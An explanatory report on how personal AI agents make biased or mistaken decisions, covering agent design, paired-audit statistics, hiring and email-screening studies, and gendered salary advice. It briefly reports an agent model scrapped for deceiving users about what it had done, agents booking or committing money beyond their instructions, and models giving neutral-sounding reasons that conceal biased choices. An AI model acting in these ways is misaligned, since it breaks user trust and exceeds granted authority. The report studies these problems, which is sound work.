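# Biased and mistaken decisions by personal AI agents

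## What personal agents decide and how a decision can go wrong

A personal AI agent is software that uses tools and accounts to act for one person, the user. It sorts the user's mail, keeps a calendar, compares products, writes messages and sometimes makes payments. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the user, while an agent takes that step itself. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, writes that these assistants typically combine information from email, calendars and other apps, remember the user's preferences and act across those services.

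Much of a personal agent's work involves decisions too small for anyone to notice. An agent sorting an inbox decides which messages the user reads first, and one looking for a plumber decides which plumbers the user never hears about. Some of these decisions are mistakes. Others look reasonable individually but show a bias towards one kind of person or seller over thousands of cases.

### Agents available in late 2026

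OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an early system of this kind, which could move through websites, filter results and prompt the user to log in. By early 2026, technology enthusiasts were running agents on OpenClaw, free software that anyone could download and modify. Many bought cheap separate computers for it so that a mistake could not damage important files, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article.

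Companies released agents for a wider public that autumn. 爱范儿's *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the new products, lists three launches in September: Meta's Muse, Manus's Cue and OpenAI's Dots. Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October. Most recently, on 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper plan and to more of Europe, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

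| Agent | Who could use it | What it may do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | The public, with a free starting tier | Handle mail, calendar, travel, shopping and household matters | 爱范儿 |
| Cue (Manus) | The public, free for a limited time after launch | Use its own mailbox, phone number and wallet, and pay within a set budget | 爱范儿 |
| Dots (OpenAI) | ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, including those in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | Work in the background and sign in to websites. US Plus subscribers can also complete purchases in ChatGPT by approving them | Ortiz |
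| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Claude Pro and Max subscribers, from a waitlist | Check mail and calendars, draft replies and follow up on unfinished work | Shao |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

### Parts and working cycle

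Each product is built around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Dots, for example, uses GPT-6 Astra. By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when its maker lets some of that text work as commands. The Star's article explains that this is possible because language models write computer code, and code can operate other software. For example, the model might write a line of code that searches a mailbox. The surrounding software runs the line and returns the result to the model as more text.

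How far those commands reach depends on the agent's tools and accounts. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and that its user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI’s Dots* that a new dot had only its own virtual computer and asked for permission when a task needed another tool. Cue, by contrast, has its own identity, so it does not always have to act through the user's accounts. 爱范儿 points out that this exposes less of the user's private data but raises new questions of safety and responsibility.

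An agent's memory carries facts and habits from one task to the next. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with what ChatGPT has stored about the user and learns how that user likes to work. An agent also has standing instructions, which apply to every task until the user changes them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes goals that the user sets, custom rules about what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before it acts.

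With these parts, the agent works in a short cycle. It reads the request and any relevant information, plans a next step, acts through a tool, and checks the result against the goal. It may repeat these steps dozens of times for one errand. The cycle can also start without a prompt from the user. Duet, for example, looks through connected accounts every few hours and messages the user when it has finished something or needs a decision, so much of its work happens between messages.

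### One request from instruction to report

Suppose a user types "find me a cleaner and book a first visit". The instruction leaves out the price, the day, the number of hours, whether the user would prefer an agency or a self-employed cleaner, and whether the agent may pay a deposit. The agent fills these gaps from memory and standing instructions or, where those are empty, from whatever the model has learned to treat as normal. An old address in memory is enough to ruin the booking. Bias at this stage is harder to notice. If the agent takes "a good cleaner" to mean "an agency with a polished website", it puts self-employed cleaners at a disadvantage before the search begins.

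Next the agent writes a query, opens a directory and reads some of the results. It may mistake an hourly price for a price per visit. It may also read only the first page, so the directory's ordering excludes most of the cleaners without anyone having compared them with those on that page.

When screening cleaners, the agent might cut about thirty listings to five using their names, reviews and descriptions of themselves. This text mixes details that matter for the job, such as experience, free days and references, with details that don't, such as a surname or a clumsy sentence in a second language. The same model reads all of it and has no built-in way to separate the relevant details from the irrelevant ones.

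The agent then picks an option from the shortlist. The order of the shortlist can affect this choice, and so can the provider's financial interests. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This plan gives Meta an interest in Muse's choices that the user does not share, though it is not evidence that those choices lean towards paying businesses.

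The agent now writes to the chosen cleaner. It could carelessly mention that the flat is empty on weekdays, or promise weekly work when the user wanted to try one visit. When it makes the booking, it could choose the wrong date or a time that clashes with another appointment. It could also exceed its authority by agreeing to a three-month contract, even a cheaper one, when the user asked only for a first visit.

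The agent's last step is to report what it did. A report such as "Booked Marta for Thursday at ten, $30 an hour, good reviews" may be accurate and still give the user no way to judge the choice, because it leaves out the other twenty-nine cleaners and the reasons for dropping them. Reports can also be false. OpenAI scrapped one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A false report is worse than most earlier mistakes because it removes the user's chance to catch them.

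Small failure rates add up over such a chain. Suppose each of the seven stages (instruction, search, screening, choice, message, booking, report) went right 98 times in 100, and nothing later corrected an earlier mistake. The whole errand would then go right about 87 times in 100, since 0.98 to the seventh power is about 0.87. These figures are invented, and an agent that checks its work well will do better. But a misread price that no check catches affects the shortlist, the choice and the report.

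### Error, bias and overreach

An error is a decision or action that fails to follow the user's instruction or serve their interest in a particular case. A bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by a feature that should not matter, such as a name or a position on the page.

Mistakes and bias call for different evidence. If the user's calendar shows a meeting on Thursday at ten and the agent books the cleaner for that hour, that booking is enough to show a mistake. But if the agent picks Marta over Fatima, that choice alone doesn't show bias, because the agent may have had a good reason. And if both are good cleaners, the user has no reason to complain about either choice.

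An agent's bias may become clear only over many decisions. For example, an agent might choose cleaners from group A in 60 per cent of cases when groups A and B are equally good and it should choose from each half the time. A user who books one cleaner can't tell that the agent favours group A. Over 200 requests, group A would get about 120 bookings instead of the 100 expected under even treatment. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 7 in either direction (the standard deviation, √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so a surplus of 20 would be hard to explain by chance. Because hardly any household hires 200 cleaners, researchers use paired audits, which change one feature, such as the name, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions.

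Bias and error can overlap. If an agent misreads foreign addresses more often than local ones, each misreading is an error and the pattern is a bias. Applying the definition of bias also takes judgement, because someone has to decide what "should not matter". Fluent English hardly matters for cleaning a kitchen, but it may matter a good deal for keeping an elderly parent company. An auditor who ignored that difference would mistake a sensible requirement for bias.

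Overreach is an action outside the authority the user gave, even if it serves the user's purpose. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, repeats a reported case in which an investor asked an agent called Instinct to find open dinner reservations and it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who heads EqualAI, an organisation concerned with AI governance, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. In the cleaning errand, the agent may book one visit because the user added "and book a first visit"; "Find me a cleaner" alone would authorise only a list.

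### Harm to the user and harm to third parties

Most accounts of agents going wrong describe harm to the user, who loses money, misses an appointment or has to apologise for a message. The Star's article describes a founder whose agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, against his instructions. Users tend to discover this kind of harm because they receive a bill.

A third party is anyone affected by an agent's decision who did not choose to use the agent. The twenty-nine cleaners are third parties, and so are people whose emails an agent ranks at the bottom of someone's inbox. When the journalist Casey Newton tested Dots, his dot turned down a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. The refusal appears reasonable, but it affected people at the radio show who had not chosen to use the dot.

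Third parties are badly placed to object to an agent's decisions. Ortiz reports that the ChatGPT app now has an activity view where users can watch, stop or redirect background work. A cleaner whom the agent screened out has no such view and usually won't know that an agent was involved. User feedback doesn't solve this, because users correct what bothers them, such as a wrong appointment, and an unfair shortlist of five competent cleaners does them no harm. Sometimes the same decision harms both the user and a third party. If the agent simply takes the first listing, a better cleaner further down loses the job and the user's flat is cleaned less well.

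### Where preferences the user never stated come from

A personal agent can favour agencies or certain surnames even if no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of human writing to predict how such text continues. That writing reflects who usually does which job, which businesses attract praise and what a trustworthy person supposedly sounds like. The model learns these patterns along with grammar and facts, and it draws on all of them when it later ranks thirty cleaners.

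In a second round of training, developers shape the model's behaviour. People, or other models that follow written guidelines, compare or grade its answers, and the developers adjust it to make the approved kind of answer more likely. This makes the model more useful and polite, but it also passes on the graders' tastes and the aims of the company that wrote the guidelines. Graders can also only judge what they see. Someone who reads a clear, friendly message about Marta and Thursday will probably approve it, and can't tell from it whether the shortlist was lopsided.

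Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use the term "implicit value transmission" for the way users may unknowingly adopt a model's values if they treat its output as neutral information. Users do not choose these values, which come from the model's training and from corporate design decisions. The paper cites studies that found systematic and reproducible leanings in the politics, cultural viewpoints and moral framings of widely used models. Those studies measured what models express, so experiments on decisions are needed to find out whether the same leanings carry over into bookings and shortlists.

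Memory also gives an agent preferences specific to its user. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch statement, describes dots as learning a user's tastes, ways of thinking and standards over time. This learning can correct a general bias in the agent's decisions, but it can also create a bias specific to that user. For example, if the user took the cheapest offer twice during a month when money was short, the agent may go on treating a low price as the goal.

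### The same tilt across many users

People who choose cleaners themselves also have prejudices, but these differ at least partly from person to person, so a cleaner whom one household rejects for a bad reason may find work with another. When the households all use the same model, they can all reject the cleaner for the same bad reason. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use Kleinberg and Raghavan's term "algorithmic monoculture" for the risk that many decision-makers who rely on one algorithm end up worse off as a group, even when it makes each of them more accurate.

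Zuckerberg's figures work out to 2.5 million people a day, a quarter of 10 million. If one in a hundred of them asked for a choice like the one between groups A and B, the 60–40 lean would shift about 2,500 bookings a day from B to A, and no single user would have reason to be suspicious.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think such convergence is inevitable. They write that it depends on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how far systems adapt to the individual, how varied the requests are, how many people take the advice and how closely action follows it. They also insist on a comparison with what people would have done otherwise, since AI advice can improve poor decisions and open up options that someone would never have considered. Memory and custom rules work against convergence by making one user's agent differ from the next. But an agent that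 books the visit itself makes convergence more likely, because the user has almost no chance to look at the list and pick somebody else.

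## Screening people and requests

Suppose a user advertises a spare room and sixty people reply. A personal agent can read every reply before the user opens one, and suggest six people to meet. It can also screen job applicants, unknown callers, emails from strangers and meeting requests. In all these tasks the agent reads text about people and decides who gets something scarce, such as a room, a job or half an hour of the user's time.

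An agent can screen people by answering yes or no about each one, giving each a score, ranking everyone in one list or picking a single winner. Users rarely specify the method, and the choice can affect which group the agent favours.

Most of the evidence comes from hiring. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* that much of the research on biased model decisions has dealt with high-profile settings such as hiring and criminal justice. Their own 506 cases come from everyday life, but they show how models act when playing people from different groups, not how models treat the people who write to them. No published audit appears to have measured whether agents favour some senders over others when sorting an inbox or arranging a calendar. The closest evidence comes from the hiring studies and one simulation of emailed requests.

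### How a paired audit works

Labour economists used paired audits on human employers long before anyone used them on software. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) describes an experiment, published in 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,112 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with four made-up applications each, two under Black-sounding names and two under white-sounding names. Employers called back the applicants with Black-sounding names 3.1 percentage points less often. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found an average callback gap of 2.1 points.

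The method is easier to apply to a language model than to an employer. An employer would notice receiving the same application under two names, but a model that reads each application in a separate session can't compare them. Researchers can therefore change only the name and repeat the test thousands of times.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured the racial gap with this formula:

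Δ = [P(yes | White) − P(yes | Black)] × 100

P(yes | White) is the model's rate of yes answers to applications with White-coded names, which are names distinctively common among white Americans. A positive Δ means the model favours White-coded names, and a negative Δ means it favours Black-coded ones.

Pairs in which both applications get the same answer cancel out. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-coded name did, and N the number of all pairs, the formula becomes:

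Δ = (b − c) / N × 100

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and N was 24,024. Dividing the difference between b and c, 510 pairs, by N gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The name did not change the answer in the other 22,628 pairs.

Could this be chance? McNemar's test answers that question using only the 1,396 pairs in which the two answers differed. If the name had no effect, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would fall on each side. The test turns the imbalance into a single number:

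χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 in the formula is a small correction because counts are whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a χ² above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and above 10.8 only one time in a thousand, so a result of 185.6 practically rules out chance.

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but these were not fully so because each job posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation by resampling whole postings, which put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points. A tiny χ² would have meant only that any gap was too small to detect with this number of pairs, not that the model was fair.

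### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to fourteen models from eight companies. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented pairs of candidates to match, giving both candidates in a pair the same education, work history, age and gender. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether a candidate should get a phone interview. For gender, they compared 48,048 pairs in each of thirteen models.

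In the table, a positive number means the model favoured White-coded or male names. Figures in brackets are too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Model | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
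| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favoured White-coded or male names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four had no clear racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. A few of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) would not be statistically significant under the stricter threshold that statisticians use when they test many models at once.

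Gao and colleagues use a gap of 1.6 points as a human benchmark. They attribute this figure, which comes from comparing similar jobs within the same employer, to the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Kline and colleagues' own headline average is 2.1 points. By either figure, GPT-3.5-turbo was at least about as biased as large American employers. Most later models had smaller gaps in the opposite direction.

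But percentage points can mislead here, because the employers contacted 24 per cent of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent. Since the model rejected so few, a gap of 2.12 points means Black-coded applicants were roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the second round of training first overcorrected the bias in human writing and then moved closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, with the gap going from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to about zero. But a single 2023 model is weak evidence of how older models behaved in general, and the study didn't test the training itself. Gao and colleagues also consider bias in either direction unfair. It could become expensive for companies, since a judge has ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face a class action over alleged discrimination.

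### What a yes-or-no answer misses

A model's yes-or-no answer can stay the same even when its assessment of a candidate changes. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) deleted required qualifications from résumés for fourteen jobs in India. When they deleted all three of the qualifications under test, Nemotron-3-Ultra's rate of yes answers fell for only two of the jobs, but its scores out of 100 fell for all fourteen. Another model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72 to 59.5 after the same kind of deletion but still shortlisted the candidate every time. Yes-or-no answers can therefore also miss bias when a name lowers the model's assessment of someone, and the harm would then show up only when the agent ranks people.

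The prompt that Gao and colleagues used also had much less detail than what a working agent reads. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple prompts that warned models against bias, and found little bias in the answers. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but they gave neutral-sounding grounds and never revealed the bias.

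A personal agent works under similar conditions, often with an instruction such as "only show me the best three". Its explanation for leaving someone out may sound sensible but provide no evidence that the person's name didn't affect the decision.

Telling a model to be fair may not be enough. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with Japanese résumés in which five models favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, while deleting the name removed almost all of it. However, other details can also hint at a person's background. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, some models treated graduates of historically Black colleges differently from graduates of mostly white ones. An agent that hides surnames from itself could therefore still be biased by details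 in the rest of the message.

### When only one requester can win

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to an agent handling mail. They asked five models to act as a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV. In a pilot, each model read one request at a time and approved every one, whichever country it came from, so an audit that used only this test would have found no bias.

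The researchers then gave the models prompts describing two people of the same academic rank, only one of whom the model could help. One person came from one of 32 countries in the Global North, a label for mostly rich countries, and the other from one of 80 in the Global South. Testing every pair of countries in both orders, with three kinds of request, four academic ranks and five models, took 307,200 prompts.

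| Model | How often it chose the Global South requester |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large commercial models mostly treated a requester's country as a sign of need. If one Global South country was ten times richer per person than another, its requesters' odds of being chosen were only a ninth to a tenth as high. When the two requesters' countries were equally rich, these models' preference for Global South requesters mostly went away: Claude chose the Global South requester an estimated 48 per cent of the time, Gemini 60 per cent and GPT-4o 35 per cent. The two small models, which anyone can download, still chose the Global South requester only 11 to 13 per cent of the time.

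These results differ from how people behave. An earlier experiment with real emails, which inspired this one, found that researchers with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive paywalled articles than those with German names. AlDahoul and colleagues accept that helping the requester from the poorer country can be a reasonable way to choose between identical requests. But a country's average income is a rough guide to what one person can afford, and a professor who lets an agent handle email may not know that it applies such a rule.

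The small models can run on a laptop or phone, so AlDahoul and colleagues see them as natural candidates for email assistants that work without a cloud service. A user who picks one for privacy might also get its bias toward rich countries. The study can't establish what causes the difference between the small and large models, since they also differ in their training data and safety training.

In a second experiment, the models chose among an undergraduate, a doctoral student, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor. GPT-4o picked the doctoral student in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same when the request was for articles, but tended to pick the tenured professor when it was for the CV. Across all the models, the undergraduate was chosen only 355 times, and in 353 of those cases the prompt listed the undergraduate first.

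That last result is a position effect, a change in someone's chance of being chosen that comes only from their place in the list. It was strongest in Llama. In the article requests, Llama chose the Global South requester 6.5 to 13.9 per cent of the time when that person came second, and 71.1 to 86.5 per cent of the time when they came first. An agent with this bias that reads its mail from newest to oldest could favour whoever wrote most recently.

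The pilot is especially relevant to calendars, because an agent that can send everyone a friendly reply still can't give two people the same half-hour. Preferences that stay hidden while the agent can accept every request may appear once the calendar fills up.

### Why audits disagree

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argues that much of the disagreement between audits comes from how researchers ask the question. Fourteen models read requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. They gave people with minority names higher priority when rating requests one at a time, but put some of the same groups lower when ranking requests side by side.

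Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the name, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also told different stories, so that the prompt no longer looked like a test, the gap grew to $121. The reason for someone's hardship mattered roughly ten times as much as the name.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with a plausible range from −0.5 to +0.2. The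 ranking results were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage.

This is the best evidence so far that recent models may treat names nearly equally when the application is short and the instructions are plain. It doesn't show how they behave with the longer, messier material that Karvonen and Marks used. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Vohra and Ravikiran tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots.

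Models may also behave better when they notice a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under four names and asked what the request was for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time and gave all four applicants the same rank. They gave tied ranks just as reliably when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. A tie is the correct answer for identical applications, so an audit of this kind can't reveal whether a model has such a preference.

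Other disagreements arise because researchers used different clues to a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different clues to the same group change a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of clue can affect both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

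This may help explain a result that seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) gave three models real profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and asked them to pick six developers out of ten. The models were less likely to choose people from Nigeria and people who used "she/her". One of the three was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured Black-coded and female names in Gao's study. However, a Nigerian address is a different clue from a Black American name. The profiles also differed in many other ways that the researchers had to adjust for statistically, so their result is weaker evidence of cause than a paired audit.

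*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested favoured female names, as most did in the study by Gao and colleagues, but also favoured stereotypically white names. The test sentences were artificial and had little in common with job applications.

The way researchers measure bias can make it appear where there is none. They sometimes compare the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) proved in *AgentFairBench* that this makes the gap look about 2.25 times as large as the noise even when the true disparity is zero, because the extremes of six random numbers tend to lie further apart than two random numbers do.

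In a hiring audit of four models, Roy and colleagues submitted the same résumés under surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and under surnames from outside those groups. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting for any model. In a parallel test with names common among American ethnic groups, three models had no significant gaps, but Nemotron had 29. Nemotron's median score for one surgeon's résumé was 78 under Hispanic male names and 85 under South Asian female names.

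Individual scores sometimes moved much further. After the researchers removed two qualifications from another version of a surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek scored it 30 under the name Rahul Damor, whose surname is from a protected group, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Nemotron's scores for a legal résumé differed in the opposite direction, with 78 for a surname from a protected group and 55 for one from outside it. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards from a very large number of scores, so they are not evidence of bias against a group and are better described as errors. An applicant who loses 40 points because of a surname is still disadvantaged, even if someone from another group lost as many elsewhere.

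Order affected the results more consistently than surnames did, but the direction varied between studies. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a list had a small advantage of about a tenth of a place, comparable to the largest effect of any name. Roy and colleagues found that all four models they tested favoured whichever résumé came second. When the stronger candidate came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek picked that candidate less than half the time. An agent's maker therefore has to measure the effect of order in the particular model and can't correct for it with one general rule.

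### A preference for machine-written text

Many people now use a model to help them write to an agent. The agent may prefer text that sounds like its own, a possible bias unrelated to ethnic background or gender.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the same facts and staying within a set length range. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the stronger.

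The major models preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points after the researchers had controlled for quality. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own version about 91 times in 100 and the human version 9 times. To check that the machine versions weren't simply better, the researchers used measures of style and content and asked 18 people to judge a sample of pairs without knowing who had written what. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

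Whether a person or a machine had written the text mattered most. Models didn't reliably prefer their own work to another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference among machine-written versions.

The result is similar for stories. According to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found stories by people and by models about equally good on nine of eleven measures, and favored the models in a small number of cases on the other two. A model acting as judge strongly preferred the machine-written stories, although nothing in the text identified the author.

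Even when all applicants use AI, some may be at a disadvantage because of the model they chose. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write 5,500 cover letters for the same set of candidates, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. Every evaluator marked down letters from the two small models that people can run free on their own computers. Letters from the lower-rated of the two, Llama-3.1-8B, scored about half a point below average. In the worst combination of writing models, about 1.8 of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker candidates because of the model that wrote their letters.

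Pagan and colleagues traced most of this to ordinary features of style, such as how closely a letter echoed the advertisement and how easy it was to read. They found little evidence that models detect hidden signs that another model wrote the text. So a person who writes plainly in a second language could be at a disadvantage even if the agent cannot tell whether the other applicants had help from AI.

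The effect was much weaker when the evaluators saw the candidate's CV as well as the cover letter. The largest gain for any writing model fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. Xu and colleagues showed their models only the summaries, which probably made the writing count for more than it would in a full application. Replies to an advertisement for a spare room are closer to the summaries-only test, since the agent may have only a few friendly paragraphs to judge by.

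## Advice and drafts that differ by who the user is

A personal agent also reads a lot about its own user. A woman who asks her agent what salary to request may have signed hundreds of emails with her first name, and the agent's memory may include her age and her children's school. If the agent suggests a lower figure than it would to a man with the same career, she may be paid less. She probably won't notice, because she never sees the advice he would have received.

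### How the user's identity reaches the model

The only information a language model has about its user is in its input. In *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for agents with memory, the agent keeps a record of the user that includes fixed details, such as a job, and learned preferences. When a request arrives, the agent retrieves the entries that seem relevant, adds them to the model's input and instructs the model to adapt its answer to them. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, pointed out that users of an assistant with memory no longer have to mention their sex or origin for it to influence an answer.

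Users give other clues by accident. An email signature contains a name, a forwarded reference includes the phrase "she led the team", and the request itself may be written in a dialect. Any of these details can trigger patterns the model learned in training.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognise such clues. They gave three models requests for advice that contained a clue that the user was Black, and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black".

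| Clue | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A memory entry stating the user's race | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| A first name (three lists of names) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| African American Vernacular English, a dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversations | Below 2% | Below 2% |

A clue can also affect a model's advice when the model doesn't recognise what it suggests about the user. The third model, OLMo2-7B, never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, but its advice varied more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. It was apparently reacting to the wording itself. An agent's maker therefore can't rule out bias by checking that the model fails to identify a user's group.

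### Salary advice for women and men

The most detailed evidence on advice comes from *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), for which Born, Curhan and Bowles sent language models 86,000 separate queries about job negotiations. They ran an exploratory study and a larger one whose hypotheses they registered in advance.

The exploratory study used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. Each request described the user as a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, and as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Everything else was the same. The recommended salaries were higher for men in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

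The advice also suggested other items to negotiate. Standard ones, such as health insurance and pensions, came up about equally often for both sexes, but less common ones did not. Advice to women contained 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89 per cent of the mentions of working with clients and 61 per cent of those of stock options or other equity in the company.

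For the larger study, Born and colleagues replaced the statement of gender with a first name and matching pronouns. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a target salary and a range, 20,000 times each. All four recommended more for men. The gap was smallest in Llama ($1,594) and largest in Claude ($15,915). These gaps were small to moderate compared with the usual spread in each model's answers.

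The models also recommended a wider range for men, which leaves more room to bargain. The gap between Claude's lowest and highest figures averaged $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

Each model then ranked 25 terms of employment by how important they were to negotiate. The table shows the largest differences as odds ratios. A ratio of 2.32 means the odds of the term ranking higher were 2.32 times as great for women as for men, and a ratio below 1 means the models ranked the term higher for men.

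| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

In total, the models ranked ten terms significantly higher for women and fourteen significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

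To test whether these differences follow a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional caregiver or a traditional breadwinner. The more closely people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women, even though no query mentioned children, a partner or a wish for shorter hours. The rank correlation was −0.71, with a plausible range from −0.86 to −0.45. A perfect match would be −1, because the researchers counted a preference for men as positive.

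The salary gap averaged $5,820 across the four models. Born and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, because the models differ so much and the result depends on how each is weighted. Every model answered the same number of queries, so the figure is close to a plain average, and leaving out Claude would cut it to about $2,500. The finding that all four models leaned the same way is more dependable.

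With that warning in mind, the average can still illustrate how a gap in starting pay grows. Suppose a man and a woman each get exactly the salary their agent suggested, $5,820 apart, and both then receive a 3 per cent raise every year. The gap is $5,820 in the first year, $5,995 in the second and about $10,200 in the twentieth. Over 20 years, it adds up to:

5,820 × (1.03²⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $156,000

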